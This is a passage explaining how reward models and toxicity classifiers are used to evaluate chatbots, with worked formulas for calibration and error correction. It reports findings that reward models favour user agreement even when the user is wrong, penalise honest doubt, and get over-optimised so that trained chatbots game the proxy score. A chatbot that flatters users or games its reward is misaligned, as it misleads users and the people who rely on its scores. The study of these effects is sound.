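A reward model learns from pairs of answers to predict which one people prefer. Developers build reward models to train chatbots. The chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Because a reward model can score any chatbot's answers, researchers also use it to report how helpful a chatbot is.

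*Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO* (2025) graded four versions of a small language model with a reward model from the OpenAssistant project, chosen partly for its "objectivity". *Trust Your Guide Only When Certain* (2026) used the reward model Beaver-7B as its main judge, after finding that it agreed with human labels of helpfulness on 81 of 100 answers.

Using a reward model to measure helpfulness stays closer to the model's original task than the other kinds of reuse do. The people who label the training pairs read the user's request and two chatbot answers, and their instructions often ask which answer is more helpful. But they report which answer looks better to them, usually before anyone has acted on it.

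### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952. If r_A and r_B are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, the probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If two responses have equal reward scores, each has a predicted 50% chance of being preferred. The higher-scoring response has a 73% chance if the difference is 1, 88% if it is 2 and 95% if it is 3. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual training loss for a pair as log(1 + e^(r_rejected − r_chosen)). The loss is 0.31 if the preferred response scores 1 higher than the rejected one and 1.31 if it scores 1 lower.

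The formula contains only the difference between the scores, so adding 5 to the score of every answer to a prompt changes no prediction. Comparisons between answers to the same prompt therefore can't show whether those scores should all be 5 points higher.

Suppose chatbot A answers 80 questions about recipes and 20 about law, while chatbot B answers 20 about recipes and 80 about law. One reward model scores every answer 1, so both chatbots average 1. A second reward model fits the training comparisons equally well but adds 5 to every recipe answer's score. Chatbot A now averages 5 and chatbot B averages 2, although their answers haven't changed. If both had answered the same 100 questions, the extra points would have raised both averages equally.

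Average scores can mislead even when the prompts are identical. If A's answer scores 10 points higher on one prompt and 1 point lower on each of nine others, A has the higher average, but the formula predicts that raters would prefer A's answer only 34% of the time. Converting each difference to a probability before averaging avoids this problem.

In practice, the part of the score that depends only on the prompt carries some information about helpfulness. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) used six reward models to select the top 30% of a pool of answers to 378 prompts. People had rated the answers' helpfulness from 0 to 4. The selected answers averaged 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for the whole pool. Subtracting each prompt's typical score from its answers' scores lowered the quality of the selection for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33. Three of the six had been trained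 on comparisons, so they had apparently learned something about which prompts had good answers, even though the formula didn't require it. Comparing average scores across different prompts relies on this by-product of training, which may vary between reward models.

Raters could also compare answers to different prompts, which would put the scores on one scale. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that the theory permits such comparisons. Raters would, however, have to answer strange questions, such as whether a recipe is better than a piece of legal advice.

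### Length, lists, confidence and agreement

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, four of them recent and close to the best available. To test for length bias, they paired an incorrect answer of about 180 words to a school maths problem with a correct one that was either about as long or padded to nearly 480 words. Padding should not affect which answer a model prefers. The oldest model did no better than chance without padding, but chose the correct answer much more often when it was padded. Several newer models chose the correct answer less often when it was padded, probably because their developers had curated the training data to remove the old preference for long answers.

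The oldest reward model is the OpenAssistant one that *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO* used to measure helpfulness. A version of the evaluated language model that only wrote longer answers could have scored better on it.

All five reward models scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". When the correct answer began with that phrase, their accuracy in choosing it over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average. These models can therefore give a chatbot a lower score for honestly expressing doubt.

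Fein and colleagues tested whether reward models favour agreement with the user. They kept only questions that each reward model got right without a suggestion from the user, then added the user's suggested answer to the prompt. The table shows how often the reward model favoured that answer.

| Reward model | User is right | User is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 60% | 63% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 100% | 58% |
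| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 84% | 43% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 89% | 31% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 96% | 24% |

Written principles don't necessarily prevent a reward model from favoring agreement with the user. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model that learned this bias even though it was fitted to preferences guided by a document discouraging flattery.

Whether a reward model's preference for a stylistic feature is an error depends on what people prefer. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya et al., 2025) used a language model to rewrite answers so that they exaggerated one feature at a time, such as length, jargon or vagueness, and had three people compare each of 100 pairs per feature. The automatic preferences conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases overall. For jargon and vagueness, reward models conflicted with people more than half the time. Reward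 models also strongly favoured answers laid out as lists, but so did people, and the conflict rate for lists was only about 15%. A score that rewards lists is therefore mostly correct as a measure of preference, but it is correct as a measure of helpfulness only if the lists help.

Removing one bias can strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small chatbot against one of the Skywork reward models and subtracted points for length. The answers got shorter, but the chatbot became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Neither problem appeared when they trained it without the penalty. They also reviewed 30 published methods for reducing bias and found too little reported evidence to show that any of them had removed a bias instead of shifting it.

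### Reward-model benchmarks

Developers use benchmarks to choose between reward models. *RewardBench 2* covers factual accuracy, maths, safety and following precise instructions, among other things. It has 1,865 prompts, most with one good answer and three bad ones, so guessing scores 25%. The best model in the paper scored 84.1%.

Malik and colleagues tested whether scores on *RewardBench 2* predict how well reward models perform in use. They had 113 reward models pick the best of 16 answers to each question from seven other benchmarks. The correlation between a model's score and the quality of its picks was 0.87.

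The benchmark was a much poorer guide to training. In 17 training runs, reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good chatbots, provided they were built from a model closely related to the chatbot and trained on similar prompts. Some of the highest scorers were built from a different starting model and often failed to improve the chatbot at all. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) gives one reason benchmark accuracy can mislead. During training, the reward model scores the chatbot's own answers, which may be very different from those in the benchmark.

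*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) also found that a better benchmark score did not always mean a better chatbot. A chatbot trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised its scores mainly by writing longer answers, while one trained with a 72-billion-parameter reward model kept its answer lengths much more stable.

These studies measure "performance in use" narrowly, mostly with automatically scored maths, coding and knowledge tests. Reward models that pick correct solutions are valuable, but the 0.87 correlation is not evidence that they can identify which answers help a person finish a task.

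### Over-optimisation

A reward score is least trustworthy for a chatbot trained to raise it, for much the same reason as a toxicity score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the score diverges from the intended goal. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as correct, as the film-review experiment did with its sentiment classifier. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised answers against the small models and scored the results with the large one.

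The small models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell. When the optimisation consisted of picking the best of n answers, the large model's score followed

R = d(α − βd)

Here α and β are constants that depend on the small model, and d is the square root of a standard measure of how far the selected answers have moved from the chatbot's usual ones. For the best of n answers, that measure is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so d is about 2.4 when n is 1,000. The score R peaks at d = α/(2β), and the improvement has disappeared at d = α/β.

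Ordinary random error doesn't easily explain the fall. If the small model's score were the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise, choosing high scorers would still raise the true score, though by less than expected. Gao and colleagues concluded that either the noise was of a different kind or something else was also going wrong.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later reported the same pattern for methods such as direct preference optimisation, which have no separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgements as the reference. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) examines the effect of additional training data, using a reference model with 70 billion parameters. The highest reference score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If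 the gain is proportional to that quantity, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million increases the gain by only 41%. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, but growth is very slow under either formula.

All three papers use a model as the reference, so they can't show when people would notice the decline. Human ratings would show that, but *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that human approval would then be both the training signal and the test, so the two would share errors, as the filter and the test did when developers used Perspective for both.

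### Preferred answers and answers that help

*A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (Balepur, Shu and colleagues, 2025) compared the plans people preferred with the plans that helped them. The 126 participants were given multi-step maths and trivia questions, each with two plans written by a language model. They said which plan they thought would help more, then received one of the two at random and tried to answer the question. A plan counted as more helpful if participants answered faster and more accurately with it, after allowing for differences in skill.

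Most users preferred the more helpful plan on 52% of the maths questions and 56% of the trivia questions, compared with 50% for guessing. Six reward models picked the more helpful plan between 51% and 60% of the time. On trivia, they predicted users' preferences 63% of the time on average but the more helpful plan only 52% of the time. On maths, the gap was much smaller, at 58% and 56%.

One question gave a basketball player's points over 15 games and asked how many three-pointers she averaged. Most users preferred a plan that worked with season totals and divided at the end. Only 30% of the people who followed it were right on their first try, compared with 100% of those who followed a plan that worked out a single game.

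These percentages probably understate how well preferences predict helpfulness. Only about seven people tried each plan, so some of the "more helpful" labels must be wrong, and even a perfect judge would score below 100%. Because users received a plan at random, Balepur and colleagues could also compare users who got the plan they preferred with users who got the other plan, without relying on those labels. The two groups were about equally fast and accurate.

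*The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found something similar with 243 programmers, who worked alone or with one of seven language models. How often programmers accepted a model's suggestions or copied its code was related to how helpful they thought it was, but not reliably to how much they got done. Models with better scores on standard coding tests did make programmers faster. This is indirect evidence about reward models, because accepting a suggestion is a different judgement from comparing two answers.

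Both studies used short tasks with checkable answers. The gap may be narrower for tasks like writing a wedding speech or a bedtime story, where success depends in large part on whether the user likes the result.

### Preference as a construct of its own

Measuring preference is legitimate. People have good reasons to care whether an answer is pleasant to read, and Balepur and colleagues warn that optimising only for task success could become paternalistic. A score presented as a prediction of preference doesn't also have to predict whether people succeed at their tasks.

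Human preference ratings still need validating. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that some ratings don't express a preference, because people usually answer even when they have no view. In their analysis of harm ratings, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. Even consistent raters may be judging different things, since one may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that preferences are probably genuine when one answer is clearly better, and suggest checking whether preferences stay the same after a delay or a change of wording.

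*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends stating which construct a score measures, in which population and under which conditions. A developer could report that, according to a named reward model, US crowd workers comparing single answers would prefer the new chatbot's answer 64% of the time. Anyone could test that claim by collecting new comparisons from similar workers. Testing whether the new chatbot is more helpful would require giving people tasks and seeing how well they do.

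## Calibrating classifier scores and correcting for their errors

Researchers can correct for some of a classifier's errors without replacing it. If they know how often it is wrong on a particular kind of text, they can adjust its scores or the totals they calculate from its labels. Both methods require people to label some of the texts first.

### What calibration means

A classifier is calibrated if its scores match how often the label turns out to be positive. In symbols, for a score S and a human reference label Y that is 1 for toxic texts and 0 for the rest,

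P(Y = 1 | S = s) = s for every score s.

To check this, a researcher sorts labelled texts into bins by score and works out the share of toxic texts in each bin. A *reliability diagram* plots that share against the bin's average score. The points lie on the diagonal if the classifier is calibrated, and below it if the scores are too high. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average distance from the diagonal, with each bin weighted by the number of texts in it:

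ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) × |share toxic in b − average score in b|

Suppose people label 1,000 chatbot answers.

| Answers in bin | Average score | Toxic answers | Share toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 0.05 | 18 | 0.02 |
| 80 | 0.40 | 8 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 6 | 0.30 |

The ECE is 0.9 × 0.03 + 0.08 × 0.30 + 0.02 × 0.50 = 0.061. It looks small because 90% of the answers are in the lowest bin, where the scores are nearly right. But only 30% of the answers scored 0.8 are toxic, and the average score (0.093) is almost three times the true rate (0.032). When toxic text is rare, the whole reliability diagram is more informative than the ECE.

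A classifier can also be well calibrated without being able to tell texts apart. One that gave every answer here a score of 0.032 would be perfectly calibrated but useless for finding the toxic ones.

### Recalibrating Perspective on tweets

In *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*, Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020) compared Perspective's scores with people's judgements of tweets sent to candidates in the 2017 British general election. They drew 1,000 tweets from a set of 8.9 million, 50 from each score band of width 0.05, and had five trained annotators label each one. They fitted a curve that converts a Perspective score into the probability that most of the annotators would call the tweet toxic.

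A score of 0.7 corresponded to a probability of only about 0.2. The curve fitted to each annotator's own labels also lay well below the diagonal, so the result did not depend on one lenient annotator. The ranking was good, with an AUC of 0.90.

To test the conversion, they fitted it on 80% of the tweets and applied it to the rest. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the label, fell from 0.25 to 0.06. Much of that improvement came from lowering the scores. No annotator called more than 103 of the 1,000 tweets toxic, so giving every tweet the same low probability would probably also have produced a Brier score below 0.1.

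After recalibration, researchers can estimate the number of toxic texts by adding up probabilities instead of counting texts above a threshold. If 50 tweets each have a 0.2 probability of being toxic, about ten should be toxic. Adding up their raw scores would greatly overstate the abuse. The calibration curve can also show that a classifier isn't worth repairing. For a second classifier, which detected hate speech, the estimated probability never exceeded 0.4, even at the highest scores.

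Vidgen and colleagues found that adding labels made their estimate of the curve less uncertain, but that the gains were slowing by 1,000 labels. The estimate was most uncertain for scores between about 0.5 and 0.8, where annotators disagreed most and researchers often set their thresholds.

### Why people call the same scores calibrated and uncalibrated

Welbl and colleagues describe Perspective's scores as calibrated probabilities, but Hartmann and colleagues call them uncalibrated. Jigsaw took the first view. VentureBeat's *How bias creeps into the AI designed to detect toxicity* quotes a Jigsaw engineer as saying that the scores "already represent probabilities".

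Both descriptions can be right, because calibration is relative to a particular set of texts. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw normalised the scores against a set that was half toxic and half non-toxic. A score of 0.7 could therefore be an accurate probability for a text from that set but a large overestimate for a text from a chatbot.

Bayes' rule gives the size of the difference. In the balanced set, the odds that a text scored 0.7 is toxic are 0.7 to 0.3, or 2.33. Since the two classes were equally common, 2.33 is also the factor by which a score of 0.7 multiplies the odds of toxicity. If only 2% of a chatbot's outputs are toxic, the odds before seeing the score are 0.02 / 0.98 = 0.0204. Multiplying by 2.33 gives odds of 0.0476, or a probability of about 4.5%.

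| Score | Half of texts toxic | 10% toxic | 2% toxic | 0.6% toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 10% | 2% | 0.6% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 21% | 4.5% | 1.4% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 50% | 16% | 5% |
| 0.98 | 98% | 84% | 50% | 23% |

The last column is realistic for web text. Welbl and colleagues report that 0.6% of the documents in C4, their training data, scored 0.5 or more. VentureBeat explains a score of 0.5 as a coin flip, but at 2% prevalence a text needs a score of 0.98 to have a 50% chance of being toxic.

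The calculation assumes that toxic and harmless texts each resemble their counterparts in the balanced set, and that only their proportions have changed. The election tweets suggest this is only roughly true. A probability of 0.2 at a score of 0.7 fits a prevalence of about 10%, but toxic tweets were probably rarer than that, since Vidgen and colleagues' sample almost certainly contained a far higher proportion of high-scoring tweets than the full collection. The tweets, or the annotators' standards, probably differed from Jigsaw's in other ways too.

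Welbl and colleagues noticed that cutting a machine-written continuation off after 20 tokens can leave a fragment such as "ass" at the end, which can wrongly trigger a toxicity classifier. Scores for longer continuations tended to agree better with human ratings.

### Thresholds on new data

A threshold that suits one dataset may not suit another, even with the same classifier. In the 2024 audit of moderation services, Perspective wrongly flagged many harmless posts in one dataset and missed most of the hateful statements in another, so a good threshold for the first would be much too high for the second. Retraining the classifier can also make an old threshold unsuitable, as Pozzobon and colleagues found when they rescored the prompts in RealToxicityPrompts.

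The choice of threshold matters most for small samples. Ivan Lewis, one of the candidates in Vidgen and colleagues' study, received ten tweets with scores above 0.7 but only two above 0.8, so raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.8 cut the apparent amount of abuse to a fifth and changed when it seemed to happen. For Diane Abbott, who received 126,000 tweets, a threshold of 0.8 gave much the same pattern over time as the recalibrated probabilities.

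Published guidance therefore has limited value. Hartmann and colleagues point out that researchers validated the recommended thresholds for Perspective on particular datasets and tasks, while later users often picked a threshold without explaining why. Unitary, which developed Detoxify, states in *How to select thresholds* that its scores are uncalibrated and tells users to choose a threshold for each class from their own data. For a language model, that means labelling a sample of its outputs.

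### Correcting the flagged rate

An evaluator can estimate what share of a model's outputs is toxic without calibrated scores. In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen showed how to estimate the prevalence of a disease from an imperfect screening test, and the same method works for classifiers.

1. Let π be the true prevalence. The toxic outputs that the classifier catches make up Se × π of the total, where Se is its sensitivity.
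2. The harmless outputs that it wrongly flags make up (1 − Sp) × (1 − π), where Sp is its specificity.
3. The flagged rate p is the sum of the two: p = Se × π + (1 − Sp)(1 − π).
4. Solving for π gives the Rogan-Gladen estimate:

π = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Suppose a classifier with a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.98 flags 3% of a model's outputs. The corrected estimate of the toxic share is (0.03 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.01 / 0.68, or about 1.5%, so about half of the flagged rate is an artefact. If the model wrote nothing toxic, the classifier would still flag 2% of its outputs.

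With these error rates, the raw rate overstates toxicity when the true prevalence is below 6.25% and understates it above that. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) likewise finds that false positives account for most of the error when violations are rare.

The formula is sensitive to small errors in the specificity estimate. If the true specificity in the example is 0.97, the estimated rate falls from 1.5% to zero, and if it is 0.99, the rate rises to 2.9%. Distinguishing these cases takes many labeled texts. With 100 harmless texts, the standard error of a specificity near 0.98 is 1.4 percentage points, and reducing it to 0.5 points takes nearly 800.

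Published corrections often rely on few labelled examples. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of items from reviews of scientific papers were similar, and corrected the results for 65,704 pairs using 164 labelled ones. GPT-5.4 wrongly matched three of the 94 dissimilar pairs, so the study treated the rate of similar pairs as zero whenever GPT-5.4 judged fewer than 3.2% to be similar. With only three errors, the true cut-off could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 9%. The study included this uncertainty in its uncertainty intervals by resampling the error rates.

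An even smaller sample can produce impossible corrected rates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) checked whether items that language models recommended were in a catalogue. For films, the specificity was estimated from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

Low sensitivity causes a different problem. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied an automatic judge that found about a fifth of the problems in agents that carry out transactions through conversation. In the paper's illustrative example, such a judge flags 10% of cases and the true rate could be anywhere from 29% to 56%. On one set the judge flagged nothing, and the paper concludes that a flag rate near zero is uninformative, which is slightly too strong. If a judge catches a fifth of all problems, a true rate of 15% would leave 100 cases unflagged only about 5% of the time,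 and a larger unflagged set would rule out even lower true rates. The danger is that the judge may catch a fifth of problems overall but none of the kind that the agent being tested has.

### When error rates differ between models

Reusing one set of error rates for several models saves labels but can make comparisons between them less accurate. Suppose 1.5% of the outputs of both model A and model B are toxic, and the classifier's sensitivity is 0.70 for both, but its specificity is 0.98 for A and 0.96 for B, perhaps because B writes more informally. The classifier flags 3.0% of A's outputs and 5.0% of B's. Applying A's error rates to both gives corrected estimates of 1.5% for A and 4.4% for B. The correction widens the false gap from 2.0 percentage points to 2.9 because it divides the difference by 0.68, which is A's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1.

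That divisor, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that flags toxic and harmless texts equally often. The worse the classifier, the more the correction magnifies any mismatch between models.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found this with real data. Language models judged whether two other models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, had answered exam questions correctly, and an answer key showed which answers were actually correct. The table gives Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen 2.5's for one of the judges.

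| Subject | True gap | Raw verdicts | Corrected, shared error rates | Corrected, separate error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | +0.003 | −0.046 | −0.089 | −0.037 |
| Biology | +0.048 | −0.127 | −0.330 | −0.002 |

In biology, Gemma 3 was slightly better than Qwen 2.5, but the shared correction made it look far worse, with a 95% interval for the difference from −0.493 to −0.194. Youden's J was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma 3's, so the judge barely distinguished Gemma 3's right answers from its wrong ones. With separate error rates for each model, the interval no longer excluded zero, but it ran from −0.635 to +0.528, which is too wide to be useful.

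The test measured correctness rather than toxicity, but the same arithmetic applies to any yes-or-no label. Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model and not trusting a shared correction if the estimates clearly differ. Checking this requires labels for every model, which reduces the labeling effort saved.

The correction fails if a developer has already discarded every output that the classifier flags. The classifier's sensitivity on the remaining outputs is zero, so a correction using error rates measured before the filtering would estimate the rate of toxic text at zero or less, however much got through.

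### Prediction-powered inference

Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced *prediction-powered inference* in 2023. It combines many classifier labels with a small random sample that people have labelled, and it doesn't require knowing the classifier's sensitivity or specificity.

Suppose a toxicity classifier flags 3.0% of 10,000 outputs. People label a random sample of 500 and find that 1.6% are toxic, while the classifier flags 3.4% of the same 500. On this sample, the classifier overstates the toxicity rate by 1.8 percentage points. Subtracting 1.8 points from 3.0% gives an estimated toxicity rate of 1.2% for all 10,000 outputs.

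A later version, PPI++, starts from the human labels and uses the classifier only to adjust for an unusual sample:

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (flagged rate overall − flagged rate in the sample)

The sample of 500 had a slightly higher share of flagged outputs than the full set, so it probably had a slightly higher share of toxic ones too. With λ = 1, the estimate is 1.2% again. PPI++ sets λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. For this classifier, that λ is about 0.34, which gives an estimate of 1.5%. For a useless classifier, λ would be close to zero and the estimate would depend almost entirely on the human labels.

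The gain depends on how common the property is. The table shows the standard error, in percentage points, for the same classifier (sensitivity 0.70, specificity 0.98) when people label 1,000 random outputs and the classifier labels a very large number.

| Method | 1.5% of outputs toxic | 25% of outputs toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 0.38 | 1.37 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 0.70 | 1.21 |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | 0.49 | 0.93 |
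| PPI++ | 0.34 | 0.90 |

When 25% of the outputs are toxic, 1,000 human labels combined with the classifier estimate the toxicity rate about as precisely as 2,300 human labels alone. When 1.5% are toxic, the combination is only as precise as about 1,300 labels, and an evaluator who used the Rogan-Gladen formula would have gotten a better estimate by ignoring the classifier. A well-behaved chatbot is closer to the 1.5% case. The Rogan-Gladen formula can still be useful at such low rates if someone has already measured the classifier's error rates on many similar texts.

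In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ was the only method to get the direction of the gap right, but its estimate of +0.149 overstated the true gap of +0.048, which lay outside its interval. In maths its estimate was −0.009, close to the truth. Fiedler also reports that in simulations from *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), the advantage over Rogan-Gladen was largest when the judge was poor.

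This correction requires a new human-labelled sample for every model. When λ is chosen for precision, the sample has to come from the model under test, because the classifier's error rates may differ on another model's outputs.

### Certifying that a rate is below a limit

Sometimes a developer needs to decide whether a chatbot's rate of unsafe answers is below a limit, such as 5%, more than they need an estimate of the rate. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) designed a statistical test for this. It converts the limit on the true rate into a limit on the rate at which the classifier flags answers, then lowers this second limit to allow for uncertainty about the classifier's errors.

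With the same classifier, a true rate of 5% would produce a flagged rate of 0.02 + 0.68 × 0.05, or 5.4%. Suppose the developer has 10,000 classifier labels and accepts a 5% risk of passing a chatbot whose true rate is at the limit. If people have labelled 100 answers and found five unsafe, the test passes the chatbot only if the classifier flags fewer than about 2.6% of its answers. With 1,000 human-labelled answers in the same proportions, the cut-off rises to about 4.4%. A chatbot with a flagged rate of 3% would therefore fail the test with 100 human labels but pass with 1,000.

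Feng and colleagues simulated the test 1,000 times in each of several settings. With 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels, it passed more of the safe models than a test using human labels alone, but only when the judge was accurate. When the judge had a sensitivity of 0.95 and a false-positive rate of 0.5, the advantage was gone. Prediction-powered methods usually did better than their test. All the practical methods did much worse than a version of the test given the judge's exact error rates, a difference Feng and colleagues call the "oracle gap".

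They also ran three experiments on real data. In two, on Jigsaw comments and on tweets, they certified the error rate of another classifier. In the third, they certified how often the language model Alpaca-7B gave unsafe answers, and found the same pattern.

The researchers say that their test guarantees control of false certification in finite samples, but the proof includes an extra error term that disappears only as the samples grow. They acknowledge that their approximations may lose precision when failures are rare, as they usually are in toxic output. Small samples can also give unreliable estimates. In four samples of 25 tweets, which the researchers chose to illustrate different outcomes, the same judge's estimated false-positive rate was 0, 0.08, 0.16 and 0.53. The last estimate led the test to certify a classifier that it should have rejected.

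Other work tries to get more from each human label. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes an adaptive way to divide the labels that shortens the confidence interval. Feng and colleagues also tried limiting the error rates to a plausible range, for example by assuming that a strong judge catches at least 80% of failures. This helped most with fewer than 50 labels, but a wrong assumption can invalidate the test. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) similarly uses constraints on how bad the judges can be.

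### What the human labels have to supply

All these methods bring a score closer to what the human labellers would have said. If the labellers judged rudeness, even a perfect correction gives only the rate of rude answers. Presenting that rate as the rate of harmful answers would be just as wrong as it was before the correction, and a narrow confidence interval would make the figure look more trustworthy.

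The labels also have to be independent of the classifier, because an error that people copy from it is not counted in its measured error rate. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the form that people filled in showed the judge's verdict, which the paper acknowledges may have biased their answers towards it.

Reasonable disagreement about what is toxic also limits calibration. Of the five people who labelled Vidgen and colleagues' sample of 1,000 tweets, one judged 12 to be toxic and another judged 103. Two classifiers, each well calibrated to one of these people's labels, would report very different amounts of toxicity. More labels from the same people would make each figure more precise but wouldn't close the gap. An evaluator can report the range or predict the share of people who would object, but still has to decide whose objections to count.
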